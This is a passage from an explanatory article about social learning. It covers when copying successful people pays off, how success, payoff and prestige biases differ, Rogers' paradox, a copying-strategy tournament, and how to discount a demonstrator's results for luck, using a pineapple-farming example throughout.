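# Copying successful people and agents: when it works and how it fails

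## What copying the successful means

Copying the successful is a way of learning in which someone who does not know what to do imitates a person who has done well. Farmers copy crop choices, investors copy portfolios, and engineers use behavioural cloning, in which they train a machine to reproduce an expert's recorded actions. Copying often takes little effort, because the copier gets the results of trials that other people ran. It can also go badly wrong. The successful person may have been lucky, may have succeeded because of something other than what the copier imitates, or may work under different conditions. When many people copy the same few winners, a whole group can end up believing and doing the same things.

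Suppose a farmer in the Akwapim South district of Ghana is about to plant pineapple for the first time and does not know how much fertiliser is profitable. Farmers there used to grow maize and cassava together for sale in the cities, then began to move to pineapple for export to Europe, which needs intensive fertiliser use. He could use individual learning, which means running his own trials at his own cost. He would apply some fertiliser, wait about thirty weeks for the fruit, see how much he earned and try a different amount. Or he could use social learning, which means learning from what others do, say or achieve. If he learns by watching a neighbour, the neighbour is the demonstrator and he is the copier.

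Conley and Udry (2008), in *Learning About a New Technology*, found that farmers in the district learn from each other in this way. They asked each farmer whom he knew and talked to about farming, and recorded everyone's inputs and output. After a contact had an unexpectedly good result, a farmer tended to move his own fertiliser use towards the amount the contact had used. Farmers who had only recently taken up pineapple responded much more than experienced ones. Both groups gave more weight to results from experienced farmers and from farmers about as wealthy as themselves.

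Neighbours may also behave alike for other reasons, such as getting the same rain. To account for this, Conley and Udry used the staggered planting dates, which show when each piece of news could have reached a farmer, and controlled for what physically close farmers were doing. They also ran the same test on the old maize and cassava mixture, about which farmers had little left to learn, and found no such effect. The farmers responded more to how surprising a profit was than to its size. They could learn little about fertiliser from a good profit that everyone expected given the weather.

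### Four cues

A newcomer can use several criteria to choose whom to copy, and they may lead him to different people. Suppose he has twelve neighbours and knows what each earned last year.

| Crop | Growers | Profits | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 7 | 40 to 56 | 48 |
| Cassava | 2 | 64 and 66 | 65 |
| Pineapple | 2 | 100 and 10 | 55 |
| Yams | 1 | 45 | 45 |

The yam grower is an old man whom half the village asks for advice.

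If the newcomer copies the person who did best, he plants pineapple, because one pineapple grower made 100. This is success bias, the tendency to copy the individuals who have done best. Its purest form is the rule "imitate the best", which means copying the single most successful individual one has observed. If he instead chooses the crop that did best, whoever grew it, he plants cassava. This is payoff bias, the tendency to copy the behaviour with the best observed results. If he copies the old man, he plants yams. This is prestige bias, the tendency to copy people whom others respect, attend to or copy. If he does what most people do, he plants maize.

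Conformity is a tendency to copy the majority's behaviour more often than its frequency alone would predict. If seven of twelve neighbours plant maize, a newcomer who copies one at random will plant maize 58% of the time without any bias. Egozi and Ram (2024), in *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics*, give the example of a table-tennis grip that 60% of players use. Learners are conforming if 80% of them adopt it, and leaning against the majority if only 40% do. The number of people who perform an action also seems to matter, separately from how often it is performed. Children and chimpanzees prefer a behaviour that three individuals each show once to one that a single individual shows three times, according to a 2018 review by Kendal, Boogert and colleagues, *Social Learning Strategies*.

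Prestige can stand in for success when success is hard to see. A skilled hunter of large, scattered game may come home with nothing for days, so an onlooker may judge skill better by noticing whom the other hunters listen to. In *Prestige-biased social learning*, Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019) distinguish prestige, where people defer freely, from dominance, where they defer out of fear. It is less clear how well prestige tracks skill. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, hunters with better reputations scored higher on aim, on the strength to draw a bow and on knowledge of animal calls, though their eyesight was no better. A survey among the Tsimane of Bolivia found no link between a man's standing and his knowledge of medicinal plants. But most of the men whom the villagers named as important held formal office, so the survey mixes up prestige with power, as Jiménez and Mesoudi point out.

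Egozi and Ram put success and prestige into one formula, and it shows how the two can come apart. Copiers choose one after another, and the chance that the next one picks demonstrator *j* is proportional to

α × (apparent success of *j*) + (1 − α) × (number of people who have already copied *j*),

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on success. Say there are two demonstrators with success scores of 0.6 and 0.4, and α is one half. The first copier picks the better one 60% of the time. But if the first three copiers happen to pick the weaker one, the two totals become 0.3 and 1.7, and the fourth copier will follow them with a probability of 85%. Egozi and Ram proved that when everyone uses the same α, the expected number of copiers still goes by success alone. So prestige changes nothing on average, and may change a great deal in any one village. They compare success bias to natural selection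 and prestige bias to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is.

### Where the terms come from

Much of this vocabulary goes back to Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, whose 1985 book on cultural evolution used the mathematics of population genetics to model how habits and skills spread. They distinguished direct, indirect and frequency-dependent bias, which Egozi and Ram explain with a game of table tennis. A spectator shows direct bias if she tries out the grips she has seen and keeps the one that works better, indirect bias if she copies the grip of the player who scored more points, and frequency-dependent bias if she chooses a grip by how common it is.

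In the 1990s, economists asked which rule for imitating others would give people the best payoffs in the long run. One answer was Karl Schlag's proportional imitation, in which a person switches to a better performer's action with a probability proportional to how much better that performer did.

In 2004 the biologist Kevin Laland gathered the scattered rules for copying into one list under two headings. "When" strategies specify the circumstances for copying: when one's usual behaviour is not working, when finding out for oneself takes a lot of effort or is risky, or when one is uncertain. "Who" strategies specify whom to copy, and Laland listed nine: copy the majority, copy rare behaviour, copy successful individuals, copy if the other is doing better, copy if dissatisfied, and copy good social learners, kin, friends or older individuals. "Copy if dissatisfied" does not quite fit under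 "who" because it does not specify whom to copy, and Kendal and colleagues group it with other rules that depend on the learner's own state. They also add a heading for "what" strategies, which includes payoff bias.

The list has since grown to at least 26 strategies, by the count of Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025), in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, who doubt that people carry around so many separate rules. In their account a person learns from experience how much each cue is worth. The value of hunting rabbit, say, is

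*Q* = *s*(rabbit) × *w*(rabbit) + *s*(others) × *w*(others),

where the *s* terms describe what the person sees, such as a plump rabbit or a crowd of rabbit hunters, and the *w* terms are weights that go up or down as rewards arrive. In their first experiment 285 people chose repeatedly between coloured squares while seeing what others had chosen. For some of them the majority was on the better square, for the rest on the worse one. Then everyone got two new squares that paid equally well. On the first choice, 92% of those who had met a helpful majority followed the majority again, against 30% of those who had met a misleading one. A second experiment, with other people's payoffs in place of their choices, came out the same way. These were short games with quick feedback, so they do not rule out a built-in leaning towards some cues. They do suggest that names like "conformity" are best taken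 as descriptions of what people do, without any claim about a fixed rule in the head.

Authors use two of the names, "success bias" and "payoff bias", in conflicting ways. Hong, in *Combining Conformist and Payoff Bias in Cultural Evolution*, notes that other writers have called payoff bias "success bias", and that Boyd and Richerson originally called it "indirect bias". *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* uses "payoff bias" to mean copying the highest-scoring demonstrators, while *Model 19*, a tutorial on simulating social learning, uses it to mean copying traits according to their payoffs. Baldini (2013), in *Two success-biased social learning strategies*, applies "success-biased" both to imitating the best individual and to "Compare Means", a rule under which a learner adopts the variant with the highest average payoff in her sample. In the village above, those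 two rules lead to different crops.

From here on, success bias means copying the person who did well, and payoff bias means copying the behaviour that did well. The distinction matters because someone who copies a successful person may also copy habits that had no part in the success, and because one person's result is a much smaller sample than the average over everyone who did the same thing.

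### Choosing between uncertain payoffs

Even an average over several neighbours is only a sample of what a crop pays. Mathematicians call this kind of problem a multi-armed bandit, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". A player faces several levers, each lever pays out at random around an average of its own, and the player learns about a lever only when somebody pulls it. Conley and Udry's model of the pineapple farmer has this form. His profit is

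*w* × (*f*(*x*) + ε) − *x*,

where *x* is the amount of fertiliser (with its price set to 1), *w* stands for growing conditions, ε is luck, and *f* is the true effect of the fertiliser, which he does not know. Each amount of fertiliser is a lever, and a harvest at one amount tells him about that amount only.

Luck makes learning from one's own experience slow. Suppose pineapple gives a good harvest in 60% of seasons and maize in 40%, and a good harvest of either is worth the same. A farmer who tries each crop for one season and keeps the one that did better, tossing a coin if they tie, ends up with pineapple only 60% of the time. Trying each for ten seasons would raise that to about 81%, but would take twenty seasons. Twenty neighbours, ten growing each crop, can supply as many results in one season. But if a drought or pest strikes the whole district, their results are much less informative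 than twenty independent ones.

Copying can also save a farmer the earnings he would expect to lose by testing a crop himself. Exploration means trying options whose value is unknown instead of using the best one known, and a season spent on one can't be spent on the other. In a simplified case where luck doesn't affect the harvest, maize always earns 5 a season, while pineapple on this farmer's land earns either 8 every season or nothing, with equal chances. Pineapple is worth 4 on average, so with one season left he should stay with maize. With ten seasons left he should try pineapple. He expects to earn 4 in the trial season, then 6.5 a season for the next nine by growing whichever crop turned out better. That makes 62.5 in total, against 50 for growing only maize. If a neighbour on the same kind of land has already tried pineapple, he can skip the trial and expect 65, so copying saves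 him 2.5 on average.

Cruz y Celis Peniche (2026), in *Risk perception is unlikely to drive underuse of social information*, gave 240 adults in the United Kingdom a two-armed bandit task in the form of an online "Farming Game". Everyone saw ten harvests of barley and ten of wheat, then said which crop was better on average. One group planted the crops themselves. A second group chose between two players, one who grew barley and one who grew wheat, and saw what that player earned. A third group also saw a picture of the player's wealth, which reflected total earnings and ranged from a basket to an industrial harvester. The harvests were identical for all three groups. The better crop was named by 79.6% of those who planted for themselves, 85.4% of those who saw only the players' payoffs, and 71.4% of those who also saw the signs of wealth.

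Each group had roughly eighty people, so the gap between 79.6% and 85.4% could easily be chance. The comparison was also a side analysis in a study about attitudes to risk. The drop in the group with the wealth pictures is larger. The pictures may have distracted people, since nobody had told them the pictures were related to earnings. In any case, an extra cue about the person did not help them judge the crop. Both groups that learned from players also misjudged the average value of their crop by almost twice as much as the people who had planted for themselves.

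### Why copying works at all

Copying can work even when the copier is bad at identifying successful people. People who have tried several ways of doing something mostly stick with the one that served them best, so the behaviour an onlooker sees has already been filtered. *Why Copy Others?* (Rendell, Boyd and colleagues, 2010) explains the success of copying in a computer tournament between learning strategies this way. Demonstrators frequently performed the most rewarding behaviour they knew, and so were "inadvertently filtering information for copiers".

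A simple example shows how much the filter can help. Suppose that the payoffs of methods are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A newcomer who tries a method at random can expect 0.5. The best of *k* random methods is worth *k*/(*k* + 1) on average, so a neighbour who has tried four and kept the best gets about 0.8, as will anyone who copies him. If the newcomer can find and copy the most successful of ten such neighbours, who have tried forty methods between them, he can expect 40/41, or nearly 0.98. Well over half of this gain comes from copying any of the neighbours, without comparing them.

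Copying works this well only if the neighbours know which of their methods is best, use it where the newcomer can see it, and farm land like his. They must also have run the forty trials themselves. If most had only copied each other, there would be far fewer results to draw on.

The new pineapple grower therefore has several decisions to make, roughly in this order. First, he has to decide whether to copy or run his own trials. If he copies, he has to choose whom, which depends on how reliable the results he sees are, meaning how much of the variation in harvests comes from skill rather than luck. Then he must decide how strongly to respond, since a neighbour who earned slightly more than he did is a weaker reason to switch than one who earned double. He has to choose what to adopt (the amount of fertiliser, the reasoning behind it, or the neighbour's advice) and check whether it suits his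 soil. Once he starts, small mistakes can lead him into situations the neighbour never faced, which engineers who train machines on expert behaviour call distribution shift, and he needs a way to correct them. At some point he may know enough to stop copying. Meanwhile, his neighbours are making the same decisions about him. If they all follow each other and ignore what they have seen on their own land, the result is an information cascade, and the variety of crops and methods in the district falls, which is homogenisation. The growers then need an arrangement of who copies whom that keeps a few of them planting something else.

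## Deciding whether to copy or to find out for oneself

Copying can save a farmer the trouble of a trial, but a village where people can copy may be no better off than one where they can't. Rogers (1988) showed this in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*. He was responding to the argument that culture must benefit those who have it, because natural selection would otherwise have removed the capacity for it. In his imaginary species, the "snerdwump", some individuals find out about their surroundings for themselves, which takes effort, and the others copy a random member of the previous generation. Copying spreads because it benefits those who copy, but once it has spread, snerdwumps are exactly as well off as before.

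### How the gain from copying disappears

The same argument applies to farmers. Suppose the right crop is worth 1 and every other crop is worth nothing. A farmer who runs his own trials always finds the right crop, but the trials cost him 0.2, so he earns 0.8. A copier pays nothing and plants what a randomly chosen farmer of the previous generation planted. Each generation, there is a 10% chance that pests or prices make a new crop the right one, and then everything people learned earlier is worthless.

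Let *p* be the share of farmers who copy, and *Q* the chance that a copier plants the right crop. He does so if conditions have not changed (a chance of 0.9) and the farmer he copied was right. With probability 1 − *p* that farmer ran his own trials and was certainly right. With probability *p* he was a copier himself, and was right with probability *Q*. In the long run, then,

*Q* = 0.9 × (1 − *p* + *pQ*),

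which rearranges to

*Q* = 0.9(1 − *p*) / (1 − 0.9*p*).

Since the right crop is worth 1, *Q* is also what a copier earns on average.

| Share who copy | Copier earns | Farmer with own trials earns | Village average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 33% | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 56% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 75% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.51 |

The first copier earns 0.90, because everyone he might copy has run trials. Others notice and give up their own trials. But as more farmers copy, they are more likely to copy one another and pass on a crop that nobody has tested for generations. Copying stops spreading when *Q* falls to 0.8, at *p* = 5/9, or about 56%. Every farmer then earns 0.8 on average, the same as before anyone copied. The village would do slightly better if about a third of its farmers copied, but at that point copiers still earn more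 than farmers who run trials, so more farmers switch to copying.

The farmers' payoffs are back where they started, but only 89% of them now plant the right crop, whereas all of them did before. The savings on trials exactly offset the losses from planting the wrong crop.

The result does not depend on these particular numbers. The payoff from running trials is the same whatever other people do. So as long as some farmers still run them, and people drift towards whichever method has the higher payoff, copying must end up with the same payoff as trials. In *Model 18*, from the same series of tutorials as *Model 19*, trials find the right behaviour only half the time. The share of copiers then settles at 83%, and the average payoff is still what it would be without copying. If conditions never change, copying takes over completely and everyone gains. In the village above, copying never spreads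 if conditions change more than 20% of the time.

### Copying selectively, and checking the result

Rogers asked what makes human culture useful, and listed features that his model lacked. Snerdwumps, the creatures in the model, don't prefer to copy successful individuals or beneficial behaviour. They never improve on what they copy, and they don't choose between copying and trying things for themselves based on how good their information is.

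That last omission matters a lot. Suppose trials cost half of the farmers only 0.05, because they have spare land, and cost the other half 0.35. If everyone ran trials, the average payoff would be 0.8, as before. Farmers with spare land earn 0.95 from trials, and a copier can never expect more than 0.9, so they keep running trials. The others would earn 0.65 from trials but 0.82 from copying, so they copy. The village average rises to 0.88, and nobody has a reason to switch. The gain lasts because the farmers who copy are those whose trials cost more.

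Some animals seem to follow a rule like this. In *Adaptive Trade-offs in the Use of Social and Personal Information*, Kendal, Coolen and Laland review experiments in which guppies had learned that only one of two feeders held food. The fish then watched others eat at the feeder that had always been empty. When a barrier meant that they would lose sight of the shoal on the way to the reliable feeder, and so be more exposed to predators, they followed the other fish. Without the barrier, they went to the feeder they had learned held food.

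A farmer can also copy first and run trials only if the copied crop disappoints. *Model 18* credits this idea to a 2007 paper by Enquist and colleagues, who called such people "critical social learners". If everyone in the village did this, copying would work nine times out of ten and a farmer would lose 0.2 to trials the tenth time, so he would earn 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98 on average. When trials succeed only half the time, as in *Model 18*, critical learners take over almost the whole population, and about 91% of them end up with the right behaviour. They also do better as they become more common, because each leaves behind a behaviour that somebody has checked.

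This assumes that a copier can tell quickly, and without losing much, that he has copied the wrong thing. A farmer who finds out by losing a harvest has already suffered much of the loss that copying was meant to spare him. Checking hardly helps with a diet whose effects take twenty years to show.

The same difference appears when people learn from machines. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) added to Rogers' model an AI system that learns the average of what the population knows. Easy access to the system left people's average understanding where it would have been if everyone had learned alone. Withholding the system whenever it was less reliable than a person's own trials did not help, because that rule only makes each person do what already benefits them most, which is how the gain disappears. Average understanding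 rose above the learning-alone level when people could look at the system's answer, reject it and try for themselves. It fell below the learning-alone level when each use of the system made a person 10% worse at learning alone. An AI system that found things out for itself, easily and reliably, raised understanding even among people who never checked it.

### A tournament between strategies

Rogers gave his copiers a single rule, but there are many others. *Why Copy Others?* describes a competition with a €10,000 prize for the best one. It received 104 entries, including three from school pupils, one of which finished tenth.

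Each entry was a strategy for simulated agents that could learn up to 100 behaviours, most of them poor and a few very good. In each round an agent made one of three moves. "Innovate" revealed the exact payoff of a random behaviour that the agent did not yet know. "Observe" revealed a behaviour that another agent was performing, with a rough estimate of its payoff and some risk of picking up the wrong behaviour. "Exploit" meant performing a known behaviour, and was the only move that earned a payoff. Copying therefore took as long as trying something new. In the standard setting, each behaviour's payoff had a 1% chance of changing per round. Agents lived for 50 rounds on average, and those that earned more left more offspring, which normally used the same strategy. Strategies first competed in pairs, and then the best ten competed all together under a wide range of settings.

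Copying did better than the organisers had expected. The winner, "discountmachine", by Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap, learned almost entirely by observing. When it was rewritten so that it could only innovate, it finished last among the ten finalists. In a direct contest with the original, the rewritten version could establish itself only when payoffs had about a 50% chance of changing each round.

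Discountmachine was also careful with old information. It estimated the present value of a behaviour as

*w*(1 − *u*)^*i* + *m*[1 − (1 − *u*)^*i*],

where *w* is the payoff it remembered, *i* the number of rounds since it learned this, *u* its estimate of how often payoffs change, and *m* the average payoff of all behaviours. The older the information, the closer the estimate moves to the average. Say an agent saw a payoff of 10 twenty rounds ago, and the average is 2. If payoffs change 1% of the time, the behaviour is still worth about 8.5. If they change 5% of the time, it is worth 4.9, and another look at what others are doing may be a better use of the round. The runner-up used the same formula, and no other finalist did. Good strategies also spent little time learning. They learned mainly when payoffs fell, and otherwise kept earning.

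In the first stage of the tournament, 53% of "observe" moves taught the agent nothing new, mostly because it already knew the behaviour it saw. Copying still won because, as described earlier, agents performed the best behaviour they knew, so copiers saw behaviours that had already been selected for high payoffs. With payoffs spread as they were in the tournament, the best of four random behaviours is worth about 2.1 times the average.

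The organisers tested this explanation by running simulations in which observers could not benefit from the demonstrators' choices, and copying did poorly. So copying succeeded in the tournament only because the demonstrators knew several options and performed the best of them. Copying a neighbour who has only ever grown maize, because his father did, lacks this advantage because he has not compared it with other crops.

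Demonstrators must also be able to tell which option is best. In *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, Taylor-Davies (2026) simulated foragers that learned which mushrooms were safe from features such as cap colour, and varied how many features they could take in. Taylor-Davies added a forager that also learned from others to a population that learned alone, and compared its lifespan with that of a newcomer that learned only alone. The social learner's advantage was greatest when foragers could take in a moderate number of features. Poor learners needed help most, but the foragers around them were poor learners too. In the simplest environments, weak foragers that let others' opinions shape their beliefs died sooner than those that learned alone, because one wrong opinion also distorted their later judgements. Copying a single action was less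 harmful.

The tournament also favoured copying because payoffs changed one behaviour at a time. An agent whose usual behaviour lost its value could see its earnings drop and switch to the next best behaviour it knew, which observers could then copy. In Rogers' model, a change makes everybody's behaviour wrong at once, and no individual ever reconsiders. Real changes can be of either kind. A pest that attacks one variety of maize is like a change in the tournament, while a drought that ruins every crop farmers know how to grow is closer to a change in Rogers' model.

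The most successful strategies still tended to give low average payoffs when everyone used them. A population of pure copiers gets new behaviour only from copying mistakes, so some members have to try new things, even when each individual does best by leaving that to others. *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge* (Rendell, Boyd and colleagues, 2011) reports that when copying was free of mistakes, heavier reliance on it went with lower average payoffs.

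### Where trial and error gets nowhere

Sometimes a trial teaches a person almost nothing. Someone who gets nine of the ten steps of a Windsor knot right can't tell from the result how close he came. *Social learning solves the problem of narrow-peaked search landscapes* (Acerbi, Tennie and Mesoudi, 2016) uses this example to explain narrow peaks. In a landscape where each point is a possible design and its height is the design's quality, a person can climb a wide peak by changing one thing at a time and keeping whatever helps. A narrow peak rises suddenly from flat ground, so he learns nothing until he is almost on it.

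Acerbi and colleagues had 80 students design a virtual arrowhead by setting its height, width, thickness, shape and colour, and test it on 30 simulated hunts in each of three seasons. A perfect design scored about 1,000 points. Twenty students worked alone, while the other sixty could also copy one of five programmed demonstrators, whose total scores they could see. In some seasons the scoring had narrow peaks, meaning that a design had to be very close to a good one to score well, and in others the peaks were wide. On the last hunt of a season, students who worked alone scored 119 points less with narrow peaks than with wide ones. For students who could copy, the gap was 50 points, and little of it remained once the researchers allowed for differences between the demonstrators' scores.

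Only ten students worked alone in each condition, though the gap between the conditions was large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. A more serious limitation is that the researchers made sure one demonstrator would find the best design in both conditions. With a real problem of this kind, perhaps nobody has found the best design, so nobody can copy it.

In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) paid 1,155 people to make ten moves through networks in which each link added or subtracted points. The best method was to accept several losses early on to reach links worth 400 points each. Because people tend to avoid early losses, they almost never found this method. A learning program that practised on 1,000 networks found it in under five minutes.

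The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. From the second generation on, every player saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one of those players, and watched and repeated that player's moves. In half of the populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were trained machines. Players knew that a player they watched might be a machine, but not which ones were.

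In the 15 populations without machines, one person out of 600 discovered the method, and four others then learned it. People learned it in all 15 populations with machines, and in nine of them some players still used it in the last generation, long after the machines had gone. By then, the 15 populations that had started with machines were, as a group, still earning about 230 points more per game than the others. In each generation, between 30% and 50% of their players could also describe the method in writing, which means many of them understood what they were copying.

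The conditions were close to ideal for copying, because scores were visible and mostly reflected the method, and the moves were easy to repeat. The 87% of players who chose the top scorer were therefore choosing well, which they could not count on where luck matters more. Still, the study gives a good idea of how large the gain can be. Boyd and Richerson (1996) observe that social learning in other animals mostly spreads behaviour that individuals could have learned by themselves. A young rat acquires a taste for a food by smelling it on another rat's fur, but it might have tried that food anyway. Copying such behaviour saves time and reduces risk, but it is practically the only way to learn a method that one person in 600 finds.

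### People often copy too little

The evidence on whether people copy too much is mixed. Rogers' argument might lead one to expect that they do. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, a 2026 review, describes a similar worry among economists that if people can watch others' trials for free, each may leave the trials to somebody else, and the group will explore too little. Some experiments find this, but many others find that people copy less than would earn them the most.

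*Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* lists similar results from Britain, the United States, Germany and Sweden. *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige* describes an online quiz in which 68 of the 225 players never copied anyone, and only 19 copied on more than half of the 100 questions. Yet players who copied more scored higher, at least when they could see how successful or prestigious the others were.

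None of these studies compared people in Western countries with people elsewhere. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* made that comparison with 292 students and the same arrowhead game, this time with real people as demonstrators. Students in Chao Zhou, a city in southern China, copied more than British students. The fitted results imply that British men copied on about 14% of hunts in the first season and men in Chao Zhou on about 26%. Students in Hong Kong and Chinese students who had recently moved to Britain copied about as much as the British students.

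The study attributes this pattern to Western influence. But most of the students who had moved came from Shanghai, Beijing or Guangzhou, so growing up in a very large city could also explain it. Either way, differences this large within China suggest that people partly learn how much to copy. That would fit Schultner and colleagues' account, in which people give more weight to others' behaviour if doing so has led to good results before.

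In the first season, British and Chao Zhou students who copied more scored higher, but this was not true in the other two groups. The best demonstrator in those two groups had done no better than an average person working alone, so students there had little to gain from copying.

It is unclear why people copy so little. Cruz y Celis Peniche concluded that people's perception of risk is unlikely to be the reason. The experiments' rules for copying may be part of it. In the arrowhead game, a player who copied had to use the demonstrator's whole design on that hunt and could not improve it until the next one. In the contests that *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* analysed, entrants could take a rival's working program and change a few lines. They copied heavily, mostly from the current leader, and at least half the code was new in fewer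 than 4% of entries.

"Too little" here means that copying more would have raised the person's own score. The arrowhead players copied demonstrators who had finished playing, so their copying did not reduce the number of people running trials. In a village, a farmer who finds out for himself may earn less than he could while giving his neighbours something worth copying.

### Signs that favour copying or trying

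A farmer deciding whether to copy a crop or run his own trial can compare the chance that the copied crop is right with what a trial is worth after its costs. In the village at the start of this section, a trial is worth 0.8. A tested crop is still right 90% of the time after one generation, 81% after two and 73% after three. So he should copy a crop that was last tested two generations ago, but run his own trial if the last test was three generations ago. The chance that the crop is right depends on when somebody last tested it, however recently people have planted it. He can ask his neighbours whether they have compared several crops themselves, and when. If they all plant what their parents planted, the agreement of twelve neighbours may be no better evidence than one old test.

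Copying looks better when a person's own trials would be dangerous or expensive, when a near miss would look just like a complete failure, and when he would soon notice that a copied method was not working. Feeling unsure is also a useful sign that copying may help. In *The evolutionary basis of human social learning* (2011), Morgan, Rendell and colleagues gave 255 people tasks such as judging whether two drawings showed the same object from different angles, and let them see other people's answers. People relied on others more when they were unsure, when the task was hard, when their own attempts cost them money, and when more of the others agreed. Where the study compared confidence with accuracy, people who felt less sure were wrong more often. These were quick judgements, and confidence may be a worse guide in slower matters such as farming or investment.

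Trying something for oneself looks better than copying when a trial takes little effort or risk and gives a clear answer, and when hardly anyone nearby has tried the alternatives. A habit that everyone shares may have persisted after the people who had a reason for it were gone. In another experiment that Kendal, Coolen and Laland describe, researchers trained a few guppies to take a roundabout route to food, then replaced them one by one with untrained fish. Three days after the last trained fish had gone, the group often still took that route, although a shorter one was open. Fish on their own switched to the shorter route sooner.

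A sudden drop in earnings can be a reason to copy or a reason to experiment, depending on whether others have suffered it too. A farmer whose crop fails while his neighbours' crops do well should look at what they are growing. If everyone's crops fail together, conditions have probably changed for all of them, and he will learn little by copying until somebody has run new trials.

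## Choosing whom to copy when success is partly luck

A farmer choosing whom to copy will probably look first at the neighbour with the best harvest. That neighbour is probably a better farmer than most, but he has probably also had good luck, because coming first among many people usually takes both. A copier can't reproduce that luck. The neighbour probably won't repeat it either, so his next harvest will tend to be closer to the village average even if he changes nothing, an effect called regression to the mean.

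### Discounting a result for luck

Suppose that a person's score is the sum of skill and luck, that the two are unrelated, and that each follows a bell curve around zero. The best estimate of the person's skill is then

expected skill = reliability × score,

with

reliability = variance of skill / (variance of skill + variance of luck).

Variance measures how widely values are spread, and is the square of the standard deviation. Reliability is therefore the share of the variance in scores that comes from skill. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016) uses a related quantity, *F*, which is the share of variance that remains among people of equal skill. *F* is close to 0 in a "skill world" and close to 1 in a "luck world", and reliability is 1 − *F*.

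Say skill has a variance of 1 and luck a variance of 3, so that reliability is one quarter. The best of 1,000 performers will score about 6.5. The winner's expected skill is a quarter of that, or about 1.6, while the most skilled of the thousand has a skill of about 3.2. So the winner is, on average, half as far above average in skill as the best person available to copy. Copying the winner is still much better than copying someone at random, whose expected skill is 0, and there is only about a 3% chance that the winner is less skilled than average.

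A copier can do better by watching more people or by watching for longer. With the same variances, and fresh luck every season, the person with the best average score has the following expected skill:

| Number of people watched | One season | Three seasons | Nine seasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 1.09 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 1.77 | 2.17 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 2.29 | 2.81 |

A learner who watches ten people for nine seasons will pick a slightly better person to copy than one who watches a hundred people for one season, and will need fewer observations. But this works only if luck is independent from season to season. A farmer who inherited the only field with a spring has the same good luck every year, so watching nine of his harvests won't show that luck contributed to his success.

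A copier can often estimate reliability from past results. If skill is stable and luck doesn't carry over from one season to the next, he can compare two seasons. If last year's ten best farmers earned 40 more than the village average, and the same ten earn 10 more this year, reliability is about 10/40, or one quarter. In sport, he can compare the actual spread of results with the spread that coin tosses would produce. *The Relative Importance of Ability, Luck and Motivation in Team Sports* (2021) does this for English Premiership rugby, in which each team plays 22 matches. If every match were a coin toss, the share of matches won would have a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 / 22, or about 0.011. The actual variance was 0.038, so luck accounted for about 30% of it and reliability was about 0.7. This method counts only luck that changes from match to match, so an injury that kept a team's best player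 out all season would look like a lack of ability.

Reliability also depends on who is being compared. If only the most skilled tenth of the 1,000 performers in the example had competed, the variance of their skill would be about 0.17 instead of 1, and reliability would drop from 25% to about 5%. They would all be good, but their ranking would be almost entirely luck. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes a similar result from a 1977 study by James March and a co-author. School superintendents in Wisconsin hardly differed in their chances of promotion or dismissal, probably because earlier rounds of selection had left only people of similar ability. In a group like that, a copier loses little by ignoring the ranking and choosing whoever is easiest to watch.

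People don't seem to make these corrections unprompted, even when judging performance is their job. *Inflated Applicants* (Swift, Moore and colleagues, 2013) found that experienced professionals favoured applicants from universities that give high grades, and employees from businesses where good results were easy to get, over equally skilled people from places where grading was tougher or good results were harder to get. They took the high numbers as evidence of ability without allowing for how easy they were to achieve.

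### When a lower score is the better sign

So far, the person with the highest score has always been the best one to copy, even though he is less skilled than his score suggests. That can change when luck affects some people's scores more than others'. Suppose each person is equally likely to be in a group where luck has a standard deviation of 1 or a group where it has a standard deviation of 3, and skill has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A farmer on irrigated land might be in the first group and one on a flood plain in the second. The copier sees only the scores.

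Reliability is 1/(1 + 1), or one half, for someone who faces little luck, and 1/(1 + 9), or one tenth, for someone who faces a lot. The copier doesn't know which kind of person he is looking at, so he has to weight the two reliabilities by how likely each case is. The person's score is itself evidence of how likely each case is.

| Score | Chance that the person faces little luck | Expected skill |
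|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 0.36 |
| 2.5 | 39% | 0.64 |
| 3.5 | 16% | 0.58 |
| 4.5 | 4% | 0.52 |
| 6 | 0.2% | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0.01% | 0.70 |

With a score of 2.5, the estimate of skill is 0.39 × 1.25 + 0.61 × 0.25, or about 0.64. With a score of 4.5, it falls to 0.52. A person who faces little luck would almost never score that high, so the copier should conclude that this person faces a lot, and that the score is weak evidence of skill. Above 4.5, the estimate rises again, because the copier is already practically certain which group the person belongs to, and within that group a higher score still means slightly more skill. But the estimate doesn't return to 0.64 until the score reaches about 6.4.

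Whom to copy therefore depends on the size of the village. Among a dozen such farmers, the top scorer will typically score about 4, where expected skill is near its lowest point, so someone who did fairly well may be a better choice. Among 1,000, the top scorer will typically score about 9.6, where expected skill is nearly 1, and is still the best choice judging by the scores.

In the example, getting this wrong loses the copier only about 0.12 of a standard deviation of skill. He would gain much more by finding out how exposed each farmer is to luck. If he knew that the farmer with a result of 2.5 was on irrigated land and the one with 4.5 was on the flood plain, he would estimate their skill at 1.25 and 0.45 respectively.

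### Success that feeds on itself

Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu published a model of this kind of reversal in 2012, in which people differ in how much one success raises the chance of the next. In a simplified form of their game, everyone plays 50 rounds. Half of the players are skilled and have a 60% chance of winning a round, and the other half have a 40% chance. For some players in each group, the rounds are independent. For the rest, the result of the first round repeats in every later round, so they win either all 50 or none.

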